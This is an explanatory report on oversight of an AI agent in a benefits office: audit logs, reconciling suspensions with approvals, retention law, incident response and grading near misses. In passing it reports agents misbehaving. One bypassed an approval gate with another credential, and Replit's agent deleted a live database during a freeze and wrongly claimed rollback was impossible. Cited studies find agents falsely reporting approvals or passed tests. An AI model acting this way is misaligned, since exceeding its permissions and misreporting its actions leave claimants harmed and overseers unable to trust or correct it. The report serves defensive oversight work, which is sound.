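A forger with full control of the log can still rewrite the whole chain. With the fingerprints 323 and 584 in place, all three entries agree and the calculation shows no error. Removing the last entry also leaves a chain without errors. The office can guard against both by sending the latest fingerprint each night to someone outside the team's control, such as the internal auditor. If the auditor holds 482 and the log now ends in 584, somebody has changed it. This method won't catch a forger who acts before the nightly copy is sent.

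A hash chain also cannot detect an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the start. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design that partly addresses this problem. One component decides whether to accept each proposed change, and every decision, including a refusal, produces exactly one entry in a log from which nothing is ever removed. But if an agent finds another credential and bypasses that component, as happened at PocketOS, the log will have no entry for the action, and only a comparison with a separate system's records will reveal it.

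### Matching suspensions to approvals

Reconciliation means matching execution records against approval records to find actions that had no valid approval. It has to start from the executions, because a team that checks only the approvals will miss any action that has none. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method for auditing agents that starts from what the agent did. The auditor names the mandate that covers each change of state, or records that none does, and counts an approval only from the moment the user gives it.

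For the benefits office, the matching rule requires every change that stopped a payment, whichever identity made it, to have an approval record with the same request number. That record must show an acceptance or a modification and meet the five conditions for a valid approval (the right person, the right action, the right content, given beforehand, and still in force). It must also not have been used for an earlier suspension.

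In October, the payment system recorded 2,400 suspensions, of which nine failed at least one test. Six of the nine had an approval dated after the execution, and three had no approval. All nine count as unapproved executions, a rate of 0.375%.

If the office checked only whether each suspension had an approval on file, 2,397 would pass, including the six approved retrospectively. A random sample of 50 suspensions would miss all nine failures about 83% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them about 30% of the time. Both sets of records are already electronic, so the office may as well match all of them.

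The nine are what remains after the team has cleared the false alarms, which have several ordinary causes:

- The clocks disagree by a few seconds.
- The approval service sends its entries in batches, and some had not arrived when the matching ran.
- A caseworker approved a request on 30 September and the payment system acted on 1 October, but the search covered only October's approvals.
- The payment system logged a failed command and a successful retry as two suspensions.
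- A caseworker suspended a payment herself, without the agent, and the record of her decision is somewhere else.

Each of these needs a written rule, preferably one that someone outside the team has agreed to, because an allowance for false alarms can also hide real failures. If the office ignores time differences of up to five minutes, it will accept an approval that a caseworker gave four minutes too late. Retries are also worth checking, because the approval may have lapsed since the first attempt.

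Reconciliation can also pass suspensions that it should not. Automatic approvals and approvals given without reading can both leave records that meet every test. Reconciliation will also miss a status change that stops payments if the payment system does not count it as a suspension. The office can find such gaps by comparing the number of suspensions in the log with the number of allowances that stopped. If the log shows that 2,400 suspensions took effect but 2,430 allowances stopped without another explanation, 30 suspensions are missing from the log.

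The team should also start from the approval requests and check what happened after each one. A suspension that went ahead after its request was rejected is a serious failure. If an approved request was never carried out, the agent or payment system may have lost it and could still act on it weeks later.

### Personal data and the volume of logs

To compare what the caseworker approved with what the payment system did, the office needs the actual names, dates and amounts, which are personal data. Sources disagree on whether to keep them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an unalterable log of every action, tool call and human approval with full parameters. The Government of Canada wants departments to log the type of each parameter, and raw values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. Under the Canadian default, an entry would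 show that the agent sent a claimant number and a date, but not which ones.

The exception should apply to gated actions, because oversight depends on knowing whether the agent suspended the right person from the right date, and nobody can tell that without the parameter values. For the thousands of wage records the agent only reads, recording the type of parameter is usually enough, provided that the wage system keeps its own record of who looked at whose file.

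Fingerprints stored in place of the values would show whether the content matched, but they could also reveal a value with few possibilities, such as a start date. Anyone who knows the claimant could calculate the fingerprint for every day of the year and see which one fits. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but an investigator still could not tell from two different fingerprints whether the date was a day out or the agent had suspended the wrong person.

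It is more useful to limit which parts of the record each reader can see. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes that auditors would see policy versions, credential scopes and overrides, while an affected person would see only the action that concerns her, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs but that incident reports include only redacted versions.

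The volume of logs is a separate problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that such logs become very large and that much of their content is repetitive, loosely structured or of little use for oversight. They recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps the critical information.

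The records needed for reconciliation are small compared with the reasoning traces. October's 2,400 suspensions produce about 4,800 approval and execution records, which fit in a spreadsheet. The office can keep these in full for a long time and store the traces separately for a shorter period. If it has to keep less, it should cut the traces first, since they help explain a failure but are not needed to establish that one occurred.

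### How long to keep them

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits as high-risk, so an EU benefits office that uses an agent for this work would probably be covered.

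The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date.

Even when the Act applies, it will not specify what the office must record. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, but it lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. Logs for those systems must identify the people who verified a result, but there is no equivalent requirement for the caseworker who approves a suspension. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromise an attacker builds up gradually may go unrecognised for six months.

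Complaints can also come late. The claimant who lost her allowance in October might not fully learn what happened until her landlord takes her to court the following summer. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have nothing to show the court. Six months is a minimum, and the Act's reference to the system's purpose suggests that offices should keep logs longer where people have more time to challenge a decision.

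Public-records law may already require this. In the United States, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers the inputs, outputs, data and audit trails of AI systems. According to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), using AI does not in itself create a federal record, and whether material qualifies depends on how an agency creates, maintains and uses it. An approval record that documents why a public body stopped paying someone seems a strong candidate, more so than an agent's discarded draft.

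How a record is classified can change its retention period considerably. Under the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2*, agencies destroy cybersecurity event logs after 30 months, though they may keep them longer for business use. Its *General Records Schedule 1.1* (2020) sets a period of six years after final payment or cancellation for certain financial transaction records, partly so that auditors can examine them. An execution record from a payment system could plausibly fall under either schedule, so the office should ask its records officer before it sets a deletion date. The National Archives explains that only a records schedule it has approved gives an agency legal authority to destroy records, so a retention period in a security policy is not enough.

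Deletion also conflicts with a log from which nothing is ever removed. If a hash chain contains claimants' details, erasing one entry breaks the chain, and an auditor cannot distinguish lawful deletion from tampering. The office can avoid this by keeping the personal details in a separate store and putting only a keyed hash of them in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes the details and logs the deletion. A lawsuit or investigation suspends this timetable, so the software must be able to stop deletion for selected cases.

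### Logs that the vendor holds

The office may own the payment system and the approval service, but the model usually runs on a vendor's computers, and the vendor may hold the only full copy of its inputs and outputs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

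Monthly reconciliation is too infrequent if the vendor keeps its logs for only 30 days. If the office matches October's suspensions on 5 November, the vendor has already deleted its logs for the first days of October. Daily matching would leave several weeks to ask for a copy. An office that handles claimants' income data may want the vendor to store nothing, but then the office has to capture the prompts and outputs itself or go without them.

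The AI Act closes only part of this gap. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the parallel duty on providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither Article 19 nor Article 26 gives the office a right to a copy. The office needs that right in its contract, along with a delivery deadline, a usable format, notice of model changes, and a promise to stop deletion when the office asks. Before the agent goes live, the office should test the arrangement by requesting the full record of one harmless action and checking whether the request number, times and model version match its own records.

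## The first hours: stop, preserve and record

Suppose the benefits office now matches suspensions against approvals several times a day. At 10:10 on a Tuesday, the results show three suspensions that the payment system carried out at 09:42 without an approval. The office sends the payment file to the bank at noon on Thursday and allowances go out on Friday, so nobody has missed a payment yet. The governance team's duty officer should confirm that the suspensions needed approval and had none, stop further suspensions, preserve the evidence, limit the effects, write a first record and tell the system owner, in that order. With three cases, this should take less than an hour.

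Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. The benefits office's plan would name who may pause the agent and explain how caseworkers suspend payments by hand while the agent is off.

### Virginia's procedure and timetable

The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics gives state agencies a procedure to adapt. Any staff member who suspects an incident reports it to the AI system owner and keeps screenshots, logs and system states. The system owner activates the plan, grades the incident, leads the investigation and notifies leadership and the people affected. An AI engineer or data scientist analyses the model's behaviour and makes technical fixes. The information security officer, together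 with the state's IT agency, preserves digital evidence and contains the incident. The data governance officer checks whether the agency broke the state's data practices law, and legal counsel reviews the agency's obligations. The state's chief data officer advises on the more serious incidents, and a communications manager deals with the public and the media.

The template sets six deadlines. The last column applies them to the benefits office, counting from 10:10 on Tuesday.

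| Deadline | What the agency does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Tells the system owner, stops the system if it is causing material harm, preserves evidence, writes down the details, grades the incident, tells management | Tuesday, 11:10 |
| 4 hours | Assembles the response team, establishes the scope, contains the incident | Tuesday, 14:10 |
| 24 to 48 hours | Notifies the people and bodies concerned | Wednesday to Thursday, 10:10 |
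| 5 business days | Completes the investigation | Tuesday of the next week |
| 10 business days | Corrects records, reverses decisions if needed, fixes controls | Tuesday, two weeks on |
| 20 business days | Reviews the lessons | Tuesday, four weeks on |

The template's steps for the first hour suit an unapproved execution fairly well, because staff know whom to call and must preserve evidence before repairs begin. Its condition for stopping the system is less suitable. The owner should do so, if possible, when the system is "causing material harm to citizens". Denying benefits is one of the template's examples, but on Tuesday morning the three claimants have not yet lost any money, and an owner who wants to keep the agent running could argue that there is no harm. A failed approval gate is reason enough to stop the actions it was supposed to control, since another unapproved action could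 run at any moment.

The deadline for reversing decisions is a bigger problem. An office could meet all six deadlines and still leave three tenants without their rent money for eleven days after Friday. It should set this deadline by the payment calendar and deal with the suspensions before noon on Thursday. The template also gives no role to caseworkers or the people who run the payment system, although the office needs both to restore the payments. Most of the incidents the template lists involve exposed personal data or inaccurate output, which may explain these gaps.

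### Confirming that approval was missing

The officer first checks that suspension is on the office's list of gated actions and that the payment status of all three claimants changed. He then looks up the request numbers in the approval service itself, in case the approvals came through late in a batch. All three requests are still waiting, and no caseworker has opened them. If he could not settle the matter within about fifteen minutes, he should treat the suspensions as unapproved, because a needless pause would delay the office's work by a morning, which is less harmful than leaving a broken gate in service.

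He also locks the three requests. Otherwise a caseworker working through her queue might approve one at 10:20, and somebody could later mistake that retrospective approval for a valid one.

### Deciding what to stop

The narrowest option is to block only the agent's suspensions. At October's rate, caseworkers would have to enter roughly 110 suspensions per working day by hand. If they fall behind, some claimants will go on receiving money that the office later reclaims, which is hard on households that have already spent it. Pausing the whole agent also halts its comparison of wages with declared income, so the office finds mismatches later and the debts grow. If the office stopped the entire payment service, nobody would receive an allowance on Friday. Only evidence that the payment system was corrupting records across many claims could justify that.

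Two published procedures favour restricting an AI system over shutting it down in all but the worst incidents. Microsoft's incident workflow for AI agents reserves the kill switch, which shuts an agent down completely, for critical incidents. For incidents one level below critical, staff disable the affected tool or make the agent read-only, and review the previous 24 hours of audit logs. In one scenario in Virginia's template, a fraud-detection system wrongly flags 50 legitimate benefit applications. The agency immediately halts automated actions based on the scores and reviews the applications by hand, and considers disabling the model only at the end.

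At 10:19, however, the officer does not know whether the gate failed only for suspensions or for letters too. He should pause the whole agent, since a pause of a few hours does claimants almost no harm, and limit the pause to suspensions in the afternoon if the logs show that the other gates worked. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises responders to consider the business impact of containment. A benefits office should include missed rent and later debts in that impact, even though claimants bear them.

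### Pausing the agent or revoking its credentials

A pause halts the agent and, if the software supports it, keeps its session intact. The Government of Canada wants the pause mechanism to be outside the agent, so it works whatever the agent does. Revoking a credential takes effect at the payment system, which makes it the stronger measure if an attacker controls the agent. But revoking can also end the session and break other jobs that use the same credential. It might also prompt the agent to try a workaround, as the credential mismatch did at PocketOS.

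The officer should therefore pause the agent first and then have the payment system's administrator withdraw the agent's right to suspend payments. If the execution records show an unfamiliar credential or network address, he should have the credential revoked at once, because somebody else may be using it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends immediate revocation when an organisation suspects a compromise. It also recommends freezing queues, which is useful after a pause too, because the agent may have sent commands that the payment system has not yet carried out. Before anyone changes the credential, the administrator should export its list of permissions.

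### Copying the evidence before making repairs

Guidance differs on whether to stop the harm or copy the evidence first. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre prioritizes stopping ongoing harm and wants containment to be reversible, while the Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. Pausing the agent largely avoids this conflict because it stops the harm and leaves most of the evidence unchanged. If the office cannot pause the agent and suspensions are still running, the officer should cut its access immediately and note what evidence this may have destroyed.

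Repairs put the evidence at greater risk. Rolling the payment database back to 09:00 may erase the execution records from 09:42, along with every legitimate change made since 09:00. Rolling back the model replaces the version that acted. A prompt fix, such as adding "never suspend without approval", overwrites the instructions in force that morning. If the office kept no earlier version, nobody can tell whether the agent had been instructed to wait. A restart can clear the text the agent was working from and any stored permission decisions. It may also fix the fault and make the failure hard to reproduce, because an approval service that did not respond at 09:42 will probably respond after a restart.

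The published procedures list some of these repairs as containment measures. Virginia's template includes prompt changes and model rollback among the measures for the first four hours, and the Coalition for Secure AI includes purging the conversation history. Both also include instructions to preserve evidence, so these repairs are acceptable once staff have copied it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory go first, followed by the text assembled for the model and the tool calls in transit. Logs, document stores and the agent's saved memory last longer, and the model and its training data last longest. An office that rents its model can reach neither end of this list. The text given to the model usually survives only if somebody set up logging beforehand,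 and the vendor holds the model. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on a large set of real investigations, but its basic rule is sensible: collect the most perishable evidence within reach first. For the benefits office, that suggests this order:

1. The agent's session, including the full text the model received before 09:42 and the replies from its tools.
2. Anything still waiting, such as approval requests, payment commands and letters.
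3. The logs of the approval service and the payment system, including errors and time-outs, from well before 09:42. The administrator should also switch off their automatic deletion.
4. The agent's saved notes, and the wage records and claim files as they stood that morning.
5. The prompt, model version, permissions and gate settings in force.

The officer stores the copies where neither the agent nor the team that runs it can alter them. For each copy, he notes its fingerprint, who made it and when. The same morning, he asks the vendor in writing to keep its logs and to state which model version handled the three requests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a vendor may update or retire a model before the investigation begins.

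### Limiting the effects

Two of the three letters are in the print queue for the afternoon post, and the officer holds them back. The third went out by email at 09:43, so somebody will have to contact that claimant.

If the officer has the suspended payments restored immediately, the change may overwrite the status, date and reason that the agent entered. If he waits for the investigation to finish, the claimants will miss Friday's payment. He can export the three payment records first and still have the payments restored in time, because the export takes a few minutes and the office has two days. Even if the payment file were due at 10:30, he could take a screenshot of each record before the change. The payment system should log the restoration as a new entry and keep the entry for the original suspension.

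A caseworker with the delegated power should restore the payments by hand the same day, without waiting to establish whether the claimants' incomes were over the limit. The office may later have to reclaim one month's allowance from a claimant who was over the limit, but if it leaves the payments suspended, tenants who were within the limit will miss the rent. The caseworker can still suspend a payment before Thursday's deadline if she has considered the case and decided to.

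### Why the agent's explanation is only a lead

The agent's notes from 09:42 read "approved, suspension applied", although the approval service lists all three requests as unopened. The note is worth checking, but it does not prove that anyone gave approval.

An agent can also be wrong about what staff can undo. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent also wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery. The officer should ask the payment system's administrator what can be undone.

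*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had done. Across 5,115 sessions, the reports covered about one action in eleven, as short reports have to leave most actions out. But the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. An agent that planned to wait for approval but didn't may also report that it waited. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that, in simulated tasks, reports after unauthorised actions were false in 70% of cases where the agent had asked permission after acting, and in 8% of the others.

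*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) offers a reason for such errors. A model generates an explanation of its behaviour by the same process as its other output, with no access to information about that process, so real introspection is unlikely. Asking a second model may not help. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran had three AI models explain the actions of an agent that adjusts electricity generation to demand. When the agent took a wrong action, the models justified it 80% to 95% of the time. Those models are now old, and each was tested on only 20 cases.

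The agent's account is still worth keeping. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares it to medical case notes, which are also self-reported but which auditors still use. The officer can check each of the agent's claims against the logs. He should copy the session before anyone questions the agent, because new questions add to the session's text and may push out older parts of it. Questioning should then take place in a copy without access to tools.

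### The first record

Burroughs's *AI Incident Response Plan Form*, Virginia's companion form, is a good starting point. It records the time of the incident and the time of discovery separately, along with the system's version, the number of people affected and a timeline of all actions. But it has a single box for the primary cause, with options such as human error and system failure, and no way to mark an entry as a guess. If the officer writes "human error" there on Tuesday morning, later readers may take it for a finding.

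The record below separates the two. It uses request numbers instead of names so that the officer can share it without identifying the claimants.

**Unapproved execution: first record.** Version 1, Tuesday, 10:48. Author: duty officer, governance team. Corrections go into a new version.

| Known | Source |
|---|---|
| The payment system suspended three allowances at 09:42, under requests 3051, 3052 and 3054. | Payment system log |
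| The commands came from the agent's own account and credential. | Payment system log |
| Suspensions require a caseworker's approval. | List of gated actions |
| At 10:16, all three requests were waiting and unopened. | Approval service |
| The approval service timed out at 09:41 and 09:42. | Approval service error log |
| The field for the approval checked is blank in all three execution records. | Payment system log |
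| The 104 other suspensions since 10:00 on Monday have valid approvals. | Second reconciliation, 10:36 |
| Two letters are on hold. The third went out by email at 09:43. | Print queue and mail log |
| The payment file goes to the bank on Thursday at 12:00. | Payment calendar |

| Guess | Evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system treated a missing reply as approval. | The time-outs and blank fields fit. No other suspension ran in those two minutes, so there is no comparison. | The payment system's setting at 09:42 |
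| Somebody switched on automatic approval. | None. | The log of changes to settings |
| A caseworker approved the requests and the service lost the entries. | The agent's notes say "approved", but the service lists the requests as unopened. | The log of what appeared on caseworkers' screens |

It is not yet known whether the three claimants' incomes are over the limit, whether other actions that require approval, including letters, ran without it, or whether this happened before Monday.

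The duty officer locked the three requests at 10:18 and paused the agent at 10:19. At 10:23, the payment system administrator exported the agent's permissions, withdrew its right to suspend payments and froze its queued commands. From 10:25 to 10:41, the duty officer and administrator copied the session, queues, logs, claim files and settings. The duty officer put two letters on hold at 10:43 and asked the vendor to keep its logs at 10:45, but the vendor has not yet replied. Nobody has restarted the agent, changed its prompt or rolled anything back.

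The head of payments needs to decide today which caseworker will restore the three payments by 16:00, who will contact the claimant who received the email, and who will enter suspensions by hand while the agent is off.

At 10:50, the officer phones the head of payments, the system owner, and sends her the record. Virginia's template puts this call first, which is necessary if only the owner can stop the system. The benefits office should instead authorise the duty officer to pause the agent himself, so that he doesn't have to wait for the owner. If she does not answer, he calls her deputy; the Government of Canada asks departments to designate one for absences. He also files the record with the governance team without waiting for payments to reply, so that a copy exists outside the team that runs the agent.

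## Grading an event that may have done no harm

At 15:30 on Tuesday, a caseworker restores the three suspended allowances, two days before the payment file goes to the bank, so nobody has lost any money. The governance team must still grade the event, because the grade determines who is told and how much work goes into finding the cause. Most available definitions start from harm. Pustozerova and colleagues note that safety reports on AI usually begin with a harmful event, while security reports assume an attacker and a victim. Tuesday's suspensions had no known attacker and perhaps no victim, but a control protecting people's rent money had stopped working.

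### Definitions that require harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates actual from potential harm. As Perset and Aranda explain in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
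- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Near misses, in which a control failed but no harm followed, count as hazards.

Tuesday's event looks like a hazard, but the office can't yet be sure. One claimant had already received her suspension letter by email, and the OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health. The office won't know how the letter affected her until someone speaks to her.

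*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions of an incident, including the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", require harm to have occurred. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm" events. These differences affect which events an agency must report to outside bodies, but the agency can use a broader definition internally.

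Version 2.0 of the Australian Government's AI policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds most central government bodies outside defence and intelligence. It adapts the OECD's definition of an incident but has no category for hazards or near misses. The OECD's definition includes any breach of a law that protects fundamental rights. The Australian definition covers a wider range of laws but counts only "harms arising from" a breach. If an AI agent stops an allowance without legal power and a caseworker restores it the same day, an agency could argue that this was an incident under the OECD's definition, but that would be much harder to argue under the Australian one.

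The policy lets agencies "designate additional circumstances" that count as incidents. An agency could do this in one sentence: "Any action on the list of gated actions that runs without a valid approval is an AI incident, whether or not harm follows." It should adopt this sentence before its agent goes live, so that nobody has to settle the definition after a failure.

### The nine October suspensions under three schemes

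The nine unapproved suspensions from October show how much the choice of scheme matters. Suppose the office finds them in early November and looks up what happened to each claimant:

- In six cases, a caseworker approved the suspension late, but before the next payment was due. All six incomes were over the limit.
- In two cases, nobody approved the suspension and the income was within the limit. The claimants phoned when their letters arrived, and a caseworker lifted the suspensions in time.
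- In one case, nobody approved the suspension and the income was within the limit, but the claimant did not phone. She missed a month's allowance.

Under the Australian definition, only the missed payment is clearly an incident. If the office had designated all unapproved executions as incidents, all nine would count.

The template from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics covers any event that compromises an AI system's compliance or proper functioning, so all nine events count as incidents from the start. It has three severity levels, with level 1 the most serious. The six late approvals fit level 3, which includes "procedural violations in AI use without data exposure".

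The three wrong suspensions are harder to grade, because a system owner could defend either level 1 or level 2. Level 1 includes automated decisions about benefits "with significant inaccuracy", and stopping the rent money of someone who qualifies for it seems significant. But the template gives only level 2 to its example of the 50 wrongly flagged benefit applications.

The larger problem is that Virginia's levels cover exposed data and inaccurate output but not missing authority. If the gate had let through 600 correct suspensions without approval, the event would still fit level 3. Only level 1 requires the system owner to alert legal counsel immediately, even though a missing approval may mean the agency had no power to act.

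Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of the company's toolkit for governing AI agents, treats a failed control as serious even if it causes no harm. P0, the top grade, covers incidents in which an agent has caused harm. P1 covers a policy bypass with "potential for harm if unchecked" and requires a response within four hours. P2 covers odd behaviour without confirmed harm, and P3 covers configuration problems that affect no users. The missed payment is therefore P0, and the other eight suspensions are P1. The workflow requires the security team to be told of any policy bypass immediately, whatever its grade.

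This scheme fits unapproved executions best, but the grade is still open to argument. One of its examples of P0 is an unauthorised financial transaction. If that includes stopping a payment, all nine would be P0. P3 includes a misconfigured policy rule, but a team that traced the failure to a wrong setting shouldn't choose P3 for that reason. A wrong setting explains why the actions ran without approval but does not make them less serious.

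| Scheme | Six approved late | Two lifted after a phone call | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Hazard | Hazard | Incident |
| Australian policy as written | Not an incident | Not an incident | Incident |
| Australian policy with the added sentence | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Virginia's template | Level 3 of 3 | Level 1 or 2 | Level 1 or 2 |
| Microsoft's workflow | P1 | P1 | P0 |

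The schemes differ most on the six late approvals. The Australian policy as written does not cover them, Virginia gives them its lowest grade, and Microsoft gives them its second highest. The argument for a low grade is that the payments would have stopped anyway, but nobody with the power to decide had established this when the payment system acted.

### Why public records cannot show how often harm follows

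A low grade for harmless cases might be reasonable if the office knew that unapproved actions rarely caused harm. The Agent Incident Registry, a public catalogue of events involving AI agents, seems a natural place to check. To compile it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026) searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and legal records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records.

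Every record has a source and a supporting verbatim quotation. The researchers excluded 52 leads that lacked such support. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all 487 records. The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so the check could catch mistakes but could not show whether two people working independently would have classified the events the same way. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

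In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. This share depends heavily on how events became public, so it doesn't show that about a quarter of agent failures do harm. Across the whole catalogue, only two of the 199 vulnerabilities that people reported through responsible disclosure involved realised harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures in which no attacker played a part. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest publishers' reports from the 336 records, the share with harm rose to 40%.

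Most harmless failures without an attacker probably go unpublished, though it is possible that failures of this kind nearly always do harm. If the benefits office published only the October suspension that cost a claimant her allowance, outsiders would see one harmful failure and miss the eight other suspensions, none of which led to a missed payment. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, whereas mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

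Only 25 of the registry's 336 records involve an agent that needed approval, and 23 of those are research demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities. The other two both involved harm, but two cases are too few to show how often approval gates fail or what happens when they do. The researchers also could not analyse whether actions were reversible, because the records contain too little information about it.

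Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times agents acted, even if the list of failures is complete. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often that use does harm. They recommend first defining who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which events count and over what period.

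The benefits office can calculate this rate from its own records by dividing the number of suspensions that ran without valid approval each month by the number that required approval. If 12 of 4,800 suspensions lack valid approval in November, compared with 9 of 2,400 in October, the count rises by a third but the rate falls from 0.375% to 0.25%. The office needs the rate to judge how well the approval check works, and the count to know how many claimants had their benefits suspended without valid approval.

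### Grading by what could have happened

Aviation regulators also have to grade events in which nobody was hurt. The *Cover Regulation*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires the grade to reflect "the safety risk of an occurrence and not its actual outcome". *The common European risk classification scheme*, also from EASA, sets out the method. An assessor identifies the worst likely accident and gives it a letter for severity, then adds up the weights of the barrier that stopped the event and the barriers that remained behind it. Sound design and maintenance have a weight of 5, while a last-moment recovery and a final category that includes luck each have a weight of 1.

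Two events could each have ended in a collision between large airliners. In the first, planning before the flight removed the danger and five more barriers remained, for a total weight of 12. In the second, a pilot swerved at the last moment and only luck remained, for a total of 2. Nobody was hurt in either case, but the scheme rates the first as low risk and the second as high risk. For statistical purposes, it gives the second 100,000 times the value of the first.

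The nuclear industry also grades failed safeguards, but it limits how high the rating can go. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes a scale with seven levels. A failure without consequences can reach level 3, "serious incident", but no higher. Rating events only on their actual consequences would put all such failures at level 0, whether they were minor faults or narrow escapes. The limit is lower for activities that could not cause a major accident. Assessors may also raise a rating by one level for problems such as inadequate procedures or a single cause that disables several safeguards.

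The benefits office should not copy the aviation arithmetic, since it has no evidence from which to assign weights to its own barriers. It can apply the same reasoning through four questions:

1. What was the worst likely result of the action? This means a result that could easily have followed, such as a missed rent payment, rather than the worst one anybody can imagine.
2. Would the office's own controls have caught and reversed the action before it hurt someone?
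3. How many people did the fault expose? The answer includes everyone whose case passed through the gate while it was faulty, even if their own approval was valid.
4. Could it happen again?

Reversibility and the potential to recur also appear among the dimensions of harm in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an introduction to its definitions. The answers lead to one of three grades:

- **Low:** the worst likely result was minor, and the office could easily reverse it.
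- **Medium:** the worst likely result was serious, but the office's controls would have prevented it, few people were exposed, and the office has removed the cause.
- **High:** the worst likely result was serious, and at least one of the other conditions for a medium grade is not met.

The office always gives a high grade to an event that has already caused serious harm, but it does not lower a grade because no harm occurred. Until it has evidence on a question, it assumes the worse answer. The first grade is therefore provisional, as the IAEA also recommends when details are missing.

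In early November, the office grades all nine October suspensions high because it doesn't yet know why they ran. If it later finds and removes the causes and establishes that few other people were exposed, the six suspensions approved late drop to medium, because a caseworker considered each case before the payment was due and could have lifted a wrong suspension. The missed payment stays high, and so do the two suspensions that the caseworker lifted after a phone call. The office's own check did not run until November, so without those calls all three claimants would have lost their allowance.

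Tuesday's three suspensions are also graded high at first. The grade can drop to medium once the office has repaired the gate and confirmed that few people were exposed. The office found the suspensions through reconciliation within 28 minutes, without depending on claimants to notice the mistake, and had two days left to restore the payments.

### Would this flood managers with trivial reports?

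Grading by potential harm will produce more reports than waiting for actual harm, and managers who receive too many may stop reading them. Experience in cyber security gives this objection some support. According to the White House's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024), US federal agencies reported 32,211 information security incidents in the 2023 fiscal year. About 99% fell into the "baseline" category for unsubstantiated or inconsequential events, and agencies classed only 11 as major. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that large numbers of alerts create heavy work for the people who must check them.

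Agencies can also find weaknesses in their controls by recording minor events. In the same figures, the largest group, 12,261 incidents, consisted of authorised users breaking their organisation's rules on acceptable use. The White House inferred that many agencies could detect such violations but had no automated means of preventing them. It could not have seen a pattern on that scale from the 11 major incidents alone. A benefits office also lacks automated prevention if its approval gate is only an instruction to the agent.

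An agency can record an event without sending it to a senior manager. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests matching the amount of supporting documentation to an incident's severity. In the benefits office, a low grade might need one line in a register, a medium grade a page on the cause and the repair, and a high grade a full investigation. Managers would read the high-grade reports individually and see the rest as monthly totals. EASA keeps data on low-risk occurrences too, because several of them together may point to a greater risk.

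The office can also write one report per fault instead of one per suspension. October's nine suspensions might begin as two reports, one on late approvals and one on missing approvals, which the team can merge if they have the same cause. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem. One risk of merging failures is that a fault that affects more people each month could remain a single entry. Each report should therefore state the number of suspensions and be open to regrading whenever that number grows.

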